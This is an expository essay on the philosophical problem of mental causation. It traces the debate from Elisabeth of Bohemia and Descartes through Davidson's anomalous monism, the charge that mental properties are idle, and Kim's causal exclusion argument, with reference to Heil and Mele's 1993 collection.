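# Mental causation: the problem as Heil and Mele framed it, and the proposed solutions

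## The problem and the terms it is stated in

Mental causation is the influence of minds on what happens, mainly on the movements of the body but also on further thoughts, as when one step in a calculation leads to the next. Suppose a thirsty woman believes the glass in front of her holds water, and reaches for it. Her belief seems to be part of the reason her arm moves. People often explain one another's behavior this way, including in professional work. *Mental Causation* (2003, since revised), David Robb and John Heil's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of economists who explain swings in financial markets by what traders believe about next month's oil price. Moral practice also assumes that minds affect what bodies do. If deliberating and deciding had no such effect, it would be hard to see why anybody should be held responsible for what their body does.

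We can ask whether the woman's belief caused her arm to move, and whether it did so because of what she believed. These questions are easy to confuse, but they can have different answers. If her belief is a pattern of activity in her brain, it can move her arm just as other brain activity does. But the nerves that run to her arm respond to the strength and timing of the signals that reach them, and it isn't obvious that the activity's being a belief *about water* helped cause the movement.

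A mental property is a feature in virtue of which a state or event is mental, such as being painful or being a belief that the glass holds water. Property epiphenomenalism is the view that mental events cause behaviour, but never in virtue of their mental properties. Hardly anyone sets out to hold this view, but several respectable premises seem to lead to it.

According to the description of Heil and Mele's essay collection *Mental Causation* (1993), some philosophers see an insurmountable dilemma in these premises. Either explanations of behaviour by belief and desire have only pragmatic standing, or the physical domain is not causally autonomous. The woman's arm moved because her muscles contracted, the muscles contracted because of signals along motor nerves, and the signals came from activity in her brain, which had physical causes of its own. If the arm would not have moved without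 something this account leaves out, then somewhere in her body a neuron or a muscle did something that no physical cause accounts for. If the account leaves nothing out, citing her belief may still help her friends predict what she will do more quickly than neuroscience could, but it doesn't seem to name anything that moved the arm. Each option has its advocates, but most theorists try to keep both the ordinary view of the mind and the autonomy of the physical.

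Heil and Alfred Mele were colleagues when they took the subject up. According to Heil's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026), he chaired the philosophy department at Davidson College from 1987 to 2004, and Mele told an interviewer at Florida State University (2018) that he taught at Davidson for 21 years before moving to Florida in 2000. The college has no connection with the philosopher Donald Davidson, who is a major figure in the debate. Heil had written his doctoral dissertation on the identity theory of mind. Mele worked on how to explain what people do, including what they do against their own better judgement; the publication list at Florida State University includes his *Irrationality* (1987) and *Springs of Action* (1992). Together they wrote a paper, "Mental Causes" (1991), on whether a thought can affect behaviour when its content depends on the thinker's surroundings, and then they edited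 the 1993 volume. The "Heil and Mele debate" is the debate they framed and collected, and they were not on opposite sides of it.

Heil and Mele's volume collects sixteen new essays by fifteen philosophers. It opens with Donald Davidson's "Thinking Causes", which answers critics who thought that his theory gave mental properties no causal role. Three of those critics, Jaegwon Kim, Brian McLaughlin and Ernest Sosa, then reply. Kim's second essay discusses the difficulties facing philosophers who want mental properties to be both causes and irreducible. Tyler Burge and Jennifer Hornsby write about causal explanation as people practise it, Lynne Rudder Baker about the metaphysics behind the problem, and Fred Dretske about how mental events shape behaviour. The last three essays, by Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, H. W. Noonan, and Sosa again, concern the contents of thoughts and how far they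 depend on the world outside the thinker. Louise Antony (1996), reviewing the book, found most of the arguments familiar but valued the collection as "a kind of canon" because it covered nearly the full range of opinion.

Mele has since written a good deal on the neuroscience of free will, which raises a different issue. The psychologist Daniel Wegner argued, partly from Benjamin Libet's experiments on the timing of decisions, that conscious intentions are products of the nonconscious processes that actually cause behaviour. If Wegner is right, it is an empirical fact that conscious willing does not cause behaviour. The difficulty about the woman's belief would remain even if he were wrong, because it doesn't depend on when a mental event happens or whether anyone is aware of it.

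### From souls to properties

The problem is much older than the terms now used to state it. In May 1643 Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia, living in exile in The Hague, wrote to René Descartes, who held that a mind is a thinking substance without extension and a body an extended substance without thought. Her first question was about causation, though their letters later turned to the passions, virtue and free will (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Elisabeth, Princess of Bohemia*). In Jonathan Bennett's modernised text of the *Correspondence between Descartes and Princess Elisabeth* (2017), she asks how a soul that only thinks can act on the bodily "spirits" that were supposed to move the limbs. She argued that how a thing moves depends on how much something pushes it, on the manner of the push, and on the surface and shape of the thing that pushes. Pushing requires contact and shape requires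 extension, and Descartes had denied the soul both. He replied that she was applying to the soul a notion fit only for bodies. People used to find it easy to think of weight as a quality that moves a rock downwards without one surface pressing on another. He said they were misapplying to rocks a notion whose proper use is to conceive how the soul moves the body. Elisabeth was unpersuaded, and with good reason. Descartes himself thought this account of weight false, so it gave her no more reason to believe that an immaterial thing can push a body than to believe that none can. She wrote that she would find it easier to concede matter and extension to the soul than to accept that an immaterial thing could move a body.

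Most philosophers have since taken roughly the view that Elisabeth found easier to accept. Her own argument is dated, because physicists now recognise causes that don't push, but the objection to souls doesn't depend on contact. If physical causes are enough to produce every movement of the body, a soul has nothing left to cause. Someone who gives up souls and takes every mental event to be an event in the brain seems to avoid this objection, since nobody finds it mysterious that one event in a body causes another. But an event in the brain has many properties, some of them mental, which raises the question of which ones mattered to the movement that followed. Antony points out the irony that this new problem comes from materialism, the doctrine that was supposed to remove the problem dualism had created. If everything that happens has a wholly physical cause, there seems to be no room for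 a distinctively mental one. Dretske (2004) likewise thought that it is materialists who have a hard time explaining how mental states could affect behaviour.

Dretske also supplied the example that best illustrates the new question. A soprano sings a high note and a glass shatters. Her singing causes the shattering in virtue of its acoustic properties. The meaning of her words is irrelevant, since the same note on a nonsense syllable would have broken the glass just as well. Dretske used the case in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). The following year, in a passage quoted in the critical essay *Dretske and the causality of reasons*, he wrote that philosophers can reject "at the outset" any theory of meaning that doesn't make a thing's having meaning one of its causally relevant properties. The essay disagrees, arguing that a reason may help to explain an action without causing it.

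The woman's belief seems troublingly similar to the song. Both have a content, which is what a mental state or representation is about, or represents as being the case. Both also have a vehicle, the physical or computational state that carries the content. Her vehicle is a pattern of neural activity, and the soprano's is a train of sound waves. Vehicles can readily cause things. A defender of mental causation wants to say that in the woman's case the content mattered too, because if she had believed that the glass held bleach, her arm would not have moved. Whether this is enough to show that the content mattered depends on what it is for a property to matter.

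### Relevance and efficacy

A square paperweight dropped into soft clay leaves a square impression. The shape of the impression comes from the paperweight's shape and its depth from the paperweight's mass, while the paperweight's colour contributes nothing. It is common sense that only some properties of a cause contribute to a given effect.

A property is causally efficacious if it helps produce the effect. It is causally relevant, in a broader sense, if it matters to a causal explanation of the effect, whether or not it helps produce that effect. "The glass broke because it was fragile" is a good explanation. Yet someone might think that the weak bonds between the molecules alone produced the breaking, and that to be fragile is only to have some such weakness or other. On that view, fragility is relevant to the breaking without being efficacious. Usage varies. The Internet Encyclopedia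 of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* reserves "efficacy" for events and "relevance" for their properties, while Robb and Heil use the two words more or less interchangeably. If a philosopher offers an account on which beliefs are relevant to behaviour, a critic can still object that the question was whether they are efficacious.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a rough three-part test for whether a property of a cause is relevant to a property of its effect. First, if both properties are present, the effect's property would have been absent had the cause's property been absent. Second, if both are absent, the effect's property would have been present had the cause's property been present. These two conditions are close to what philosophers call difference-making, in which the effect is present when the cause is present and absent when the cause is absent, in relevantly similar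 circumstances. Third, the cause's property must not merely accompany another property that is responsible for the effect. For example, when a fire melts a nearby piece of wax, the wax would have stayed solid if there had been no smoke, because there would have been no fire, but the heat melted the wax, not the smoke.

The woman's belief seems to meet the first two conditions. If she had not believed that the glass held water, she would not have reached for it, and if she had started without the belief, acquiring it would, other things being equal, have led her to reach. Philosophers disagree about the last condition, because the physical properties of her brain might be related to what she believed as heat is to smoke. The analogy may be a bad one, since smoke and heat are separate products of a fire, whereas a belief and the brain activity underlying it seem much more closely connected.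 Much of the disagreement is about what that connection is.

### How the mental might depend on the physical

One answer is token identity, the claim that each particular mental event is a particular physical event. Suppose Alice sneezes and Bob catches her cold. Her sneeze is both a loud noise and an emission of virus, so it is one event with two properties. Similarly, the woman's coming to believe that there is water in the glass may be the same event as some change in her cortex. Token identity settles the first question about her reach in the belief's favour. It leaves the second open, because an event can have properties that make no difference to a given effect. Alice's sneeze gives Bob a cold by being an emission of virus, and its loudness plays no part.

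Type identity is the stronger claim that a mental property is itself a physical property, as being round is the same property as being circular. If it is true, the second question goes away as well, because the mental property does whatever the physical property does.

The best-known reason for doubting type identity comes from functionalism. Functionalists hold that to be in pain is to be in a state with a certain causal profile. Tissue damage causes the state, which then causes moans, attempts to repair the damage and the belief that one is in pain. In a human being, some neural state fits this profile, and its presence makes it the case that the person is in pain. Philosophers say that a physical property realizes a mental property on a given occasion when it makes it the case that the mental property is present. But the same physical property need not realize pain in every creature. The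 state that fits the profile in an octopus may differ drastically from the one in a human being, and a creature from another planet might have no neurons at all. If both can feel pain, then pain is multiply realizable, meaning that different physical properties realize it in different creatures or on different occasions. Functionalists conclude that if pain can occur without a given neural property, the two are not the same property. Some philosophers reject this conclusion, but it persuaded enough people to make the second question urgent again.

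Most of those it persuaded still think that mental properties depend on physical ones. They typically add that the mental supervenes on the physical, meaning that there can be no difference in mental properties without some difference in physical ones. The face in a mosaic supervenes on the tiles in this sense. Nobody can alter its expression without altering the tiles, though replacing a tile with an exact match changes nothing in the face. Likewise, if the mental supervenes on the physical, the woman could not have lacked her belief about the water while everything physical, in her and around her, was the same. Supervenience is a weaker claim than identity, and less informative, because it describes how the mental varies with the physical without explaining why. Nonreductive physicalism is the view that mental properties are distinct from physical ones but depend on physical realizers.

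### Completeness and overdetermination

The other half of the problem comes from the completeness of the physical, the principle that every physical effect that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. For example, a physiologist can trace the causes back from the woman's arm to her muscles, nerves and brain without having to appeal to anything nonphysical. Most of those who accept the principle treat it as an empirical claim, based on the record of physics and physiology. If the world involves chance, the principle can be weakened to require only physical causes that fix the probabilities of their effects.

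The completeness of the physical does not by itself rule out nonphysical causes. It would still hold if the movement of the woman's arm had one sufficient cause in her brain and another in her soul. The movement would then be overdetermined, meaning that it had two distinct causes, each sufficient for it. The usual example is a man hit at the same instant by two bullets from a firing squad, either of which would have killed him. Such cases can happen, but many philosophers refuse to believe that they happen every time anyone does anything on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects their objections, including that the arrangement would be absurd, that it looks like bad engineering and that it would be an "intolerable coincidence".

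These objections sound more like expressions of disbelief than arguments, and the charge of coincidence depends on a comparison with bullets from two unrelated rifles, which may not hold. A mental property and its realizer are not independent in that way, so their regular appearance together needs no luck. E. J. Lowe made a similar point in defense of a dualism in which minds and bodies depend on each other systematically. But if the mental property is present only because the physical one is, it is tempting to conclude that the physical property does all the causing and the mental property is wrongly credited with the effects.

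The last two terms are broad and narrow content. Broad content depends partly on a thinker's surroundings or history. If two women are alike in every intrinsic respect but each is looking at a different glass, their beliefs are about different glasses, and to that extent those beliefs have broad content. Narrow content is content that any two intrinsically identical thinkers must share.

In the introduction to a later collection, discussed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Mental Causation and Ontology*, S. C. Gibb recommends treating mental causation as a family of related metaphysical puzzles. At least three of them bear on the woman and her glass. If causes and effects must fall under strict laws, and there are no strict laws about beliefs and desires, then her belief seems to have moved her arm only in virtue of its physical properties. The exclusion problem is that if the physical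 realizer of her belief was sufficient for the movement, the distinct mental property seems to have played no part in causing it. If the content of her belief depends on things outside her head, it is hard to see how that content could affect muscles and nerves that respond only to what happens inside her body.

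## Davidson: mental events are causes because they are physical events

The difficulty about strict laws comes from Donald Davidson's *Mental Events* (1970), where he raised it in order to resolve it. Davidson accepted three principles that many philosophers had thought inconsistent. The first is that some mental events interact causally with physical ones. If somebody sank the *Bismarck*, his perceptions, calculations and decisions helped to move his body, and those movements helped to sink the ship. The second is that wherever one event causes another, a strict law covers the two. A strict law has no exceptions and no escape clause such as "other things being equal", though it can be probabilistic if it includes everything that could affect the outcome. The third is that there are no strict laws for predicting or explaining mental events.

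These principles seem to conflict in the case of the woman who reaches for her glass. If her belief caused her arm to move, a strict law covers the belief and the movement. That law would seem to be about beliefs, but Davidson denied that there are any strict laws about beliefs.

His solution depends on the difference between an event and a description of it. Davidson takes an event to be something that happens once, at a particular time, like the eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79. If that eruption was also the most famous event of the year, then the most famous event of the year destroyed Pompeii, although no law of nature connects fame with destruction. One event causes another however anyone describes them. But a law is a statement, and it applies to events only under the descriptions it uses. So a strict law might cover the woman's belief and her reach without containing any word for belief.

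### From the three principles to token identity

Davidson counts an event as mental if it has a description that makes essential use of a verb like "believe", "intend" or "notice". This definition is so broad that it includes the collision of two distant stars, because we can describe it as the collision that happened just when Jones noticed a pencil rolling across his desk. Davidson didn't mind, since he was going to argue that mental events are physical, and events wrongly included in this way are physical anyway.

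In the argument below, *m* is the woman's coming to believe that the glass holds water, and *p* is the movement of her arm.

1. *m* caused *p*.
2. So *m* and *p* have descriptions under which a strict law connects them.
3. That law isn't psychological, because too many things outside the mind affect it (a blow to the head, for example) for psychology to have exceptionless laws of its own. It doesn't connect mental descriptions with physical ones either, because there are no strict laws of that kind.
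4. So the law is a physical law.
5. So *m* has a physical description, and an event with a physical description is a physical event.

Davidson concludes that each mental event is identical to a particular physical event (token identity), at least if it causes or results from a physical one. He called this position anomalous monism, "monism" because there is only one kind of event and "anomalous" because mental events, described as mental, fall under no strict laws. Earlier identity theorists, and many of their opponents, had assumed that only a discovered correlation between kinds of mental event and kinds of brain event could justify identifying the two. Davidson instead derived the identity from the absence of strict correlations. One can therefore know that the woman's belief is a physical event without knowing which one.

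In 1970 Davidson assumed without argument that causes need strict laws. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism*, he later offered several arguments for the assumption, but they support at most the weaker claim that causes fall under laws of some sort, perhaps with exceptions. The move from "not mental" to "physical" at step 4 also needs the premise that only physics could ever supply strict laws. Late in his career, Davidson conceded that a strict law would describe the distribution of matter and forces over a region much larger than the agent. A belief might then have "some" physical description merely because it occurs in the Milky Way, so it is unclear how much we learn about the belief from knowing that it has one.

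### Why Davidson thought there could be no strict psychophysical laws

Davidson begins with the measurement of length, which requires "longer than" to be transitive. If one rod is longer than a second and the second is longer than a third, the first must be longer than the third. A surveyor who seemed to find three rods that broke this rule could blame her test or decide that the rods weren't rigid. But Davidson thinks such rules partly constitute their subject matter, so if she gave up the rule altogether, she would no longer be talking about length.

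In psychology, he thinks, norms of rationality correspond to them. We can't assign beliefs to a person one at a time. The woman's reaching for the glass is evidence that she thinks it holds water only if she wants a drink and doesn't think the water is poisoned, and we learn about those attitudes from other things she says and does. To make sense of the whole pattern, we have to find her mostly consistent and right. She can make mistakes, but if we attribute too much confusion to her, there is no longer any subject for her to be confused about.

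Physics has no such requirement. If there were a strict law that anyone whose brain is in a certain state believes that the glass in front of them holds water, a technician with a scanner could establish what the woman believes from that alone. But if she called the glass empty and went to the tap, we would sooner doubt the law than accept that she had the belief. Davidson thought that we must always be ready to revise our view of what somebody thinks as we get more evidence about what would make sense of them, and a strict law would prevent that.

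This is suggestive, but it leaves a gap. The brain state might occur only in people whose other attitudes fit the belief, in which case the scanner's results would always match the sympathetic interpreter's judgments. According to the *Oxford Handbook of Philosophy of Mind* entry *Anomalous Monism*, several philosophers, including Brian McLaughlin, have made this objection to Jaegwon Kim's reconstruction of the argument. We may wonder how physical laws could match the requirements of rationality, but we can't assume that they don't. Davidson himself said that he had no proof. He even allowed that some physical predicate might happen to apply to exactly the same events as a mental predicate, and denied only that such a match could be a law.

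Davidson also accepted that there are rough generalizations about the mind. If mental events of some kind have usually accompanied physical events of some kind, we often have good reason to expect them to do so again. But he doubted that anyone could remove the exceptions. Suppose we say that a man believes there is life on Mars if he answers "yes" when asked. We would have to add that he understands English, takes the sounds as a question and means to answer it, and each addition is another mental condition. A physicist can hope to sharpen a rough generalization by adding more physics, but Davidson thought that a psychologist who wanted a strict law would have to stop talking about beliefs.

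### The charge that mental properties are idle

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gus decides to light the room and flips a switch. If Davidson is right, the decision is a physical event, and it caused Gus's finger to move. But the strict law that covers the two events describes the decision only in physical terms, so the fact that it was a decision seems to have contributed nothing. Frederick Stoutland, Ted Honderich and Ernest Sosa made versions of this objection in the early 1980s. In effect, they charged that Davidson's account keeps mental events as causes but implies property epiphenomenalism.

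Honderich's version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism* reports it, begins with green fruit on a scale. The fruit moves the pointer because of its weight, not its colour. Honderich explained the difference by saying that a strict law connects the pointer's movement with the fruit's weight but not with its colour. He concluded that only properties that figure in strict laws are causally relevant. Combined with Davidson's principles, this implies that mental properties are never causally relevant.

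The explanation proves too much, because it also applies to properties that aren't mental. Scales can jam, so there is no exceptionless law about fruit and pointers either. If strict laws describe the distribution of matter and forces over large regions, they are unlikely to include the properties that neuroscientists study, and Honderich's principle would make the firing of Gus's motor neurons as causally irrelevant as his decision. It is also questionable to infer what is responsible for an effect from what causation requires. Nobody can talk without having been born, but having been born isn't what gives people the ability to talk. Similarly, an event may need physical properties to cause anything, but it doesn't follow that only those properties matter to what it causes.

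### "Thinking Causes" and the replies

Davidson gave a more radical answer in "Thinking Causes" (1993), his essay in Heil and Mele's volume. He denied his critics' assumption that when an event causes something, it does so in virtue of some of its properties and not others. In his view, one event causes another, and there is no further fact about whether it did so "as mental" or "as physical".

Suppose a bomb brings down a bridge, and the explosion is the most newsworthy event of the day. Someone who says that the most newsworthy event of the day brought down the bridge has correctly identified the cause, but hasn't helped us understand the collapse. One event causes another however we describe them, although the description affects whether a statement explains anything. Davidson can therefore agree that the colour of the fruit is irrelevant, if this means that mentioning the colour doesn't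 help explain where the pointer went. For him, "mental" and "physical" are likewise two ways of describing events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares asking which of them was responsible for the movement of Gus's finger to asking whether the decision had its effect because of its description in English or its description in German. On this view, no property, mental or physical, moved the finger.

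Davidson could also explain why we need mental descriptions. If somebody asks Gus why he flipped the switch, and he replies that activity in his brain made his muscles contract, he hasn't answered the question. They wanted to know why flipping it seemed worth doing to him, and he can explain that only by giving his reasons. Davidson had argued since 1963 that the reason for which a person acts must also be a cause of the action, so he regarded such explanations as causal.

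Davidson then tried to satisfy his critics on their own terms. He wrote that properties are efficacious "if they make a difference to what individual events cause", and argued that mental properties do so because they supervene on physical properties. If two events differ mentally, they must also differ physically, and the critics already grant that physical differences affect what events cause.

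This is the weakest part of the paper. The expression of the face in the mosaic supervenes on the tiles, but that doesn't mean it acts on them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, philosophers usually appeal to supervenience because they think the physical facts explain the mental ones, but Davidson needed the mental facts to explain the physical ones. It is also uncertain how strong a form of supervenience his theory allows. He settled for a weak form, which guarantees that physically identical events are mentally identical in the actual world but not in possible worlds where the laws or the past are different. *A dilemma for anomalous monism* examines the objection, often credited to Kim, that weak supervenience doesn't explain how the mental depends on the physical, while a stronger form is incompatible with anomalous monism. It concludes that this is a false dilemma,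 but that a related one remains unresolved.

Kim, McLaughlin and Sosa replied in the same volume that Davidson had missed the point. Each concedes that mental events can cause physical events, so none accuses him of making Gus's decision powerless. They ask how the decision could have moved the finger by being a decision. McLaughlin had conceded more in 1989, when he argued that laws with exceptions could make mental properties relevant even if all the strict laws were physical, so Davidson's principles don't by themselves make mental properties irrelevant. Kim doubted that anomalous monism was entitled to such laws. Much as Honderich had, he argued that because causes need physical properties, they act in virtue of them. Sosa had been making the objection for nearly a decade, and his concession about events doesn't weaken it, because it had always concerned their properties.

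The critics are right that the independence of causation from description doesn't settle the matter. Whether one suitcase is heavier than another also doesn't depend on how we describe them, yet the heavier one is heavier in virtue of its mass. To dismiss the question about Gus's decision, Davidson must also claim that there are no properties, in his critics' sense, for causes to act in virtue of. He did belong to a nominalist tradition that rejects such properties and uses only predicates, the words that apply to things. But that is a large metaphysical commitment, and a philosopher could accept all three of his original principles without it.

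### Whether the decision made a difference

Ernest LePore and Barry Loewer (1987) tried to show that anomalous monism leaves mental properties with a causal role even if the critics' question is a fair one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they held that one event's having a property F *brings about* another event's having a property G when four conditions hold:

1. The one event causes the other.
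2. The cause is F and the effect is G.
3. If the cause had not been F, the effect would not have been G.
4. The cause's being F and the effect's being G are logically and metaphysically independent.

Gus's decision appears to pass the test. It was a decision to turn on the light, and it caused a finger movement that was a flipping of the switch. If it had not been a decision to turn on the light, the movement would not have been a flipping of the switch. The decision also meets the independence condition, because people sometimes decide to turn on a light and then forget, and sometimes flip a switch by leaning on it. This condition excludes properties that would pass trivially, such as *being the cause of a switch-flipping*.

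None of this requires a strict law about decisions. Striking a match doesn't always light it, because the match may be damp, but after a match has lit we can be confident that it wouldn't have lit if nobody had struck it. Laws with exceptions can support statements about what would have happened, and Davidson seems to allow that psychology has such laws.

The trouble is that removing one property often removes another, as with the smoke and the heat of the fire that melted the wax. An objector can say the same about Gus, and argue that to find out whether it mattered that his decision was a decision, we should remove that property and hold the physical properties fixed. Gus would then surely flip the switch anyway, since the physical properties fall under an exceptionless law that guarantees the result. In the usual jargon, the physical properties *screen off* the mental one. Many physicalists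 would answer that the test is impossible, because nothing mental can vary while everything physical stays the same. Davidson can't easily say this, because the weak supervenience he accepted allows worlds in which it happens.

LePore and Loewer conceded that the physical properties screen off the mental property, but they argued that the mental property also screens off the physical ones. If Gus's decision had lacked its actual physical properties but had still been a decision to turn on the light, then, other things being equal, he would still have flipped the switch. So if screening off showed that a property was irrelevant, the physical properties would be irrelevant too, which hardly anybody believes.

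Louise Antony (1991) replied that Davidson can't claim this symmetry. We can use a strict law to work out what happens when the physical properties are fixed. But if only the mental property is fixed, she argued, we can't say what the decision would have caused, because anomalous properties don't constrain the causal structure of the world.

Her reply is decisive if "anomalous" means that mental properties fall under no laws at all. If it means only that they fall under no strict laws, we can still say what such a decision would usually have caused, so the symmetry still partly holds. I think the better objection concerns what makes the conditional about Gus true.

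Kim argued that the flipping depends on the mental property only because the mental property depends on a physical one, and that the physical property is what brings the flipping about. The fact that the event was a decision would then contribute nothing to causing the flipping, even if LePore and Loewer's counterfactual claims are all true.

### Laws that hold other things being equal

Jerry Fodor (1989) thought that LePore and Loewer's requirement was too weak. He wanted mental properties to be sufficient for their effects, not just that the effects would not have occurred without them. On his account, a property makes a difference if an event's having it is enough, given the laws, for some other event to occur. The relevant law for Gus might be that if someone wants a thing, believes they can get it by acting in a certain way, and judges that way best, then other things being equal they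 will form the intention to act that way and carry it out.

The phrase "other things being equal" seems to imply that Gus's mental states aren't sufficient for his flipping the switch, because he might want light, judge it best to flip the switch, and then faint. Fodor answered that when other things *are* equal, Gus's wanting, believing and judging are sufficient. He thought no one could reasonably require more of a mental property. Striking a match, too, is sufficient for lighting it only when other things are equal.

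Philosophers disagree about whether Davidson could adopt this account. Davidson and McLaughlin thought he could, whereas Fodor himself, Antony and Kim had doubts. The Oxford Handbook entry distinguishes two readings of Davidson's view. On the more permissive one, psychology has laws with exceptions, as biology and geology do. On the other, generalizations about belief and desire are norms for what a rational person ought to think or do, not laws of any kind. "Mental Events" favours the permissive reading, since Davidson says there that rough generalizations about the mind give us reason to expect further cases to be similar. But he valued them mainly as evidence that a strict law, in some other vocabulary, underlies the particular case, whereas Fodor needs them to be more than evidence.

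Even if Davidson can have such laws, we can ask why they hold. If people with Gus's desires and beliefs tend to flip switches only because each of them has some physical property that makes fingers move, the physical properties may produce the whole effect, and the mental property again seems to contribute nothing. Fodor's account gives us good reason to call Gus's decision causally relevant as a decision, but it doesn't show that the property of being a decision is efficacious.

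### What remains of the charge

For those who reject Davidson's view of properties, this doubt about efficacy is the part of the charge that still stands. The part that depended on strict laws looks much weaker, because a rule that disqualifies decisions for lacking strict laws also disqualifies the weight of fruit. But the doubt doesn't depend on strict laws, and a philosopher could give up anomalous monism entirely and still face it. In a 1998 passage quoted at the head of *Kim on Causal Exclusion 2*, Kim wrote that the exclusion problem requires no doctrine about strict laws or the anomalism of the mental, and arises from "a perfectly intuitive and ordinary understanding of the causal relation".

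Those who accept Davidson's view can't state the doubt, because on that view no property produces anything, but they still have to say why mental descriptions explain what happens. (Heil and Robb would later try to dissolve the doubt while keeping properties, by holding that the mental property is the physical one.) Davidson's answer works well for actions, which we understand by learning the agent's reasons, but less well for some of their consequences. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, a decision to quench one's thirst can explain why a glass of water moves to one's lips. The decision makes drinking reasonable, but it can't make the movement of a glass reasonable, and a physical explanation of that movement is already available. If the decision helps to explain where the glass went, it must do so in some way other than by showing that the action made sense.

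## Kim: a mental property is reducible to a physical one or does nothing

Jaegwon Kim agreed with Davidson's other critics that events have their effects in virtue of some of their properties. He also thought that anyone who accepts two ordinary physicalist commitments, supervenience and the completeness of the physical, will have trouble explaining how mental properties can have effects if they are distinct from physical ones. Kim says in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005) that he first stated the argument explicitly in 1992. He raised the same problem in "The Nonreductivist's Troubles with Mental Causation" (1993), his essay for Heil and Mele's volume, and developed it in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998).

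The 1993 essay compares nonreductive physicalists with the emergentists of the early twentieth century, such as Samuel Alexander and C. D. Broad. Emergentists thought that new properties appear when matter becomes complex enough. As Kim describes their view, these properties bring new causal powers, including the power to influence the processes they emerged from. Kim argues that nonreductive physicalists also need this "downward" causation if mental properties are to have any effects, but can't accept it and remain physicalists.

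### The argument in two stages

Suppose the woman's belief that the glass holds water causes her to decide to reach for it. Let M be the property of having the belief and M\* the property of deciding to reach. "M causes M\*" means that an instance of M causes an instance of M\*. If the mental supervenes on the physical, her brain has a physical property P that guarantees M, and a moment later a physical property P\* that guarantees M\*.

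The first stage concerns why she made her decision when she did. One answer is that her belief caused it. Another is that her brain had P\*, which guaranteed that she would be making that decision whatever had happened beforehand. Kim thinks these answers compete, and that the only good way to reconcile them is to say that M caused M\* by causing P\*. To cause a supervenient property, you have to cause one of the physical properties it supervenes on. Nobody can make a painting more beautiful without changing it physically, and to get rid of a headache you have to do something to the brain. Kim thinks telepathy is hard to believe in for the same reason, unless one person's thought could somehow alter another person's brain.

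Block (2003), in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, sees no competition between the two answers, because a nonreductive physicalist expects a decision to have both an earlier mental cause and a simultaneous physical base. But Block doesn't dispute the conclusion that M must cause P\*, and the headache case makes that conclusion plausible even if Kim's argument for it isn't.

The second stage is about what causes P\*. P is sufficient for M, and M is supposed to be sufficient for P\*, so P is sufficient for P\*. This gives P\* two sufficient causes at the same moment. They aren't independent, as two bullets from a firing squad are, because M is there only because P is. So we must reject either M or P as a cause of P\*. If we reject P, the completeness of the physical requires another physical cause of P\* at that moment, and we face the same choice between that cause and M. Kim therefore rejects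 M as a cause.

This leaves a single causal process from P to P\*, with a mental property accompanying each. The woman's belief is still a reliable sign that she will decide to reach, but Kim thinks it doesn't produce the decision, just as one shadow of a moving car doesn't produce the next. The argument can skip the first stage for a bodily effect, such as the movement of her arm, because that effect is already physical.

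The argument relies on these claims:

1. **Supervenience.** Whenever someone has a mental property, they have some physical property that guarantees it.
2. **Completeness.** If a physical event has a cause at a given time, it has a sufficient physical cause at that time.
3. **Exclusion.** If an event has a sufficient cause at a given time, nothing distinct from that cause also causes the event at that time, unless the event is overdetermined.
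4. **No overdetermination.** Mental properties and their physical bases don't overdetermine their effects.
5. **Distinctness.** Mental properties are not physical properties.
6. **Efficacy.** Mental properties have effects.

These claims can't all be true. Given efficacy and the first stage, M causes P\*. Given completeness, P\* also has a sufficient physical cause, which by distinctness isn't M. Exclusion and the ban on overdetermination then imply that M doesn't cause P\*. The argument doesn't determine which claim is false, and each of the last five has philosophers who reject it. Most of the labels below come from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem*.

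| Claim rejected | Who rejects it | What they say about the woman's arm |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Interactionist dualists and many emergentists | Physical causes alone were not enough to move it |
| Exclusion | Compatibilists, including many nonreductive physicalists | The belief and its physical base both caused the movement, and don't compete |
| No overdetermination | A few dualists | It had two sufficient causes |
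| Distinctness | Reductionists | The mental cause was the physical cause |
| Efficacy | Epiphenomenalists | The mental property did nothing to move it |

Giving up supervenience wouldn't help much, since the argument about bodily effects doesn't need it. Autonomists reject the principle behind the first stage. They think mental events cause other mental events but no physical ones, so they can say that the woman's belief caused her decision, but not that it caused her arm to move.

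Kim thinks no physicalist can give up completeness or supervenience, and he doesn't see how anyone could successfully challenge exclusion, so distinctness is the only claim left to give up. He concludes that if we want mental properties to have effects, we had better take reduction seriously "whether we like it or not".

### Events, properties and the exclusion principle

Someone who accepts token identity might object that if the woman's coming to believe that the glass holds water *is* a change in her brain, then P\* has only one cause, so there is nothing to exclude. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri, in *The "Supervenience Argument"*, point out that Kim moves from the claim that M and P are different properties to the claim that their instances are different events. Without that step, his premises show only that every mental event with effects is a physical event, which is Davidson's conclusion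 reached without relying on strict laws.

Kim's theory of events would fill the gap. On this theory, an event is an object's having a property at a time, so different properties make different events. But many nonreductive physicalists define their position as token identity without type identity, and the theory rules that out from the start. Kim's better reply is to restate the argument in terms of the properties in virtue of which events cause their effects, as Block already understands it. Token identity is then not enough to escape the argument. A nonreductive physicalist would also have to agree with Davidson that events don't cause things in virtue of their properties.

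The theory of events also raises a problem for the exclusion principle. When Brutus murdered Caesar, he killed him. Killing and murdering are different properties, since some killings aren't murders, so the theory seems to imply that there were two simultaneous events. The killing and the murder had many of the same effects, but they didn't overdetermine those effects, because the murder couldn't have happened without the killing. By the exclusion principle, they must be one event after all. As Marras and Yli-Vakkuri note, Kim could say that an object's having a property counts as an event only for some properties. He would then need to explain which ones, and in 1993 he had expressed doubt about whether mental properties are among them.

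Exclusion seems plausible given Kim's view of causation as production, in which a cause generates its effect. It isn't enough that the effect would not have happened without the cause. If P generates P\* all by itself, M seems to have nothing left to contribute. But Block doubts that causal contributions at different levels can be added up in this way. If there are causal laws about beliefs and also causal laws about neurons, each can specify a sufficient cause without reducing the other's contribution. Raatikainen (2018), in *Kim on Causation and Mental Causation*, goes further and argues that the exclusion argument doesn't fit well with any systematic theory of causation.

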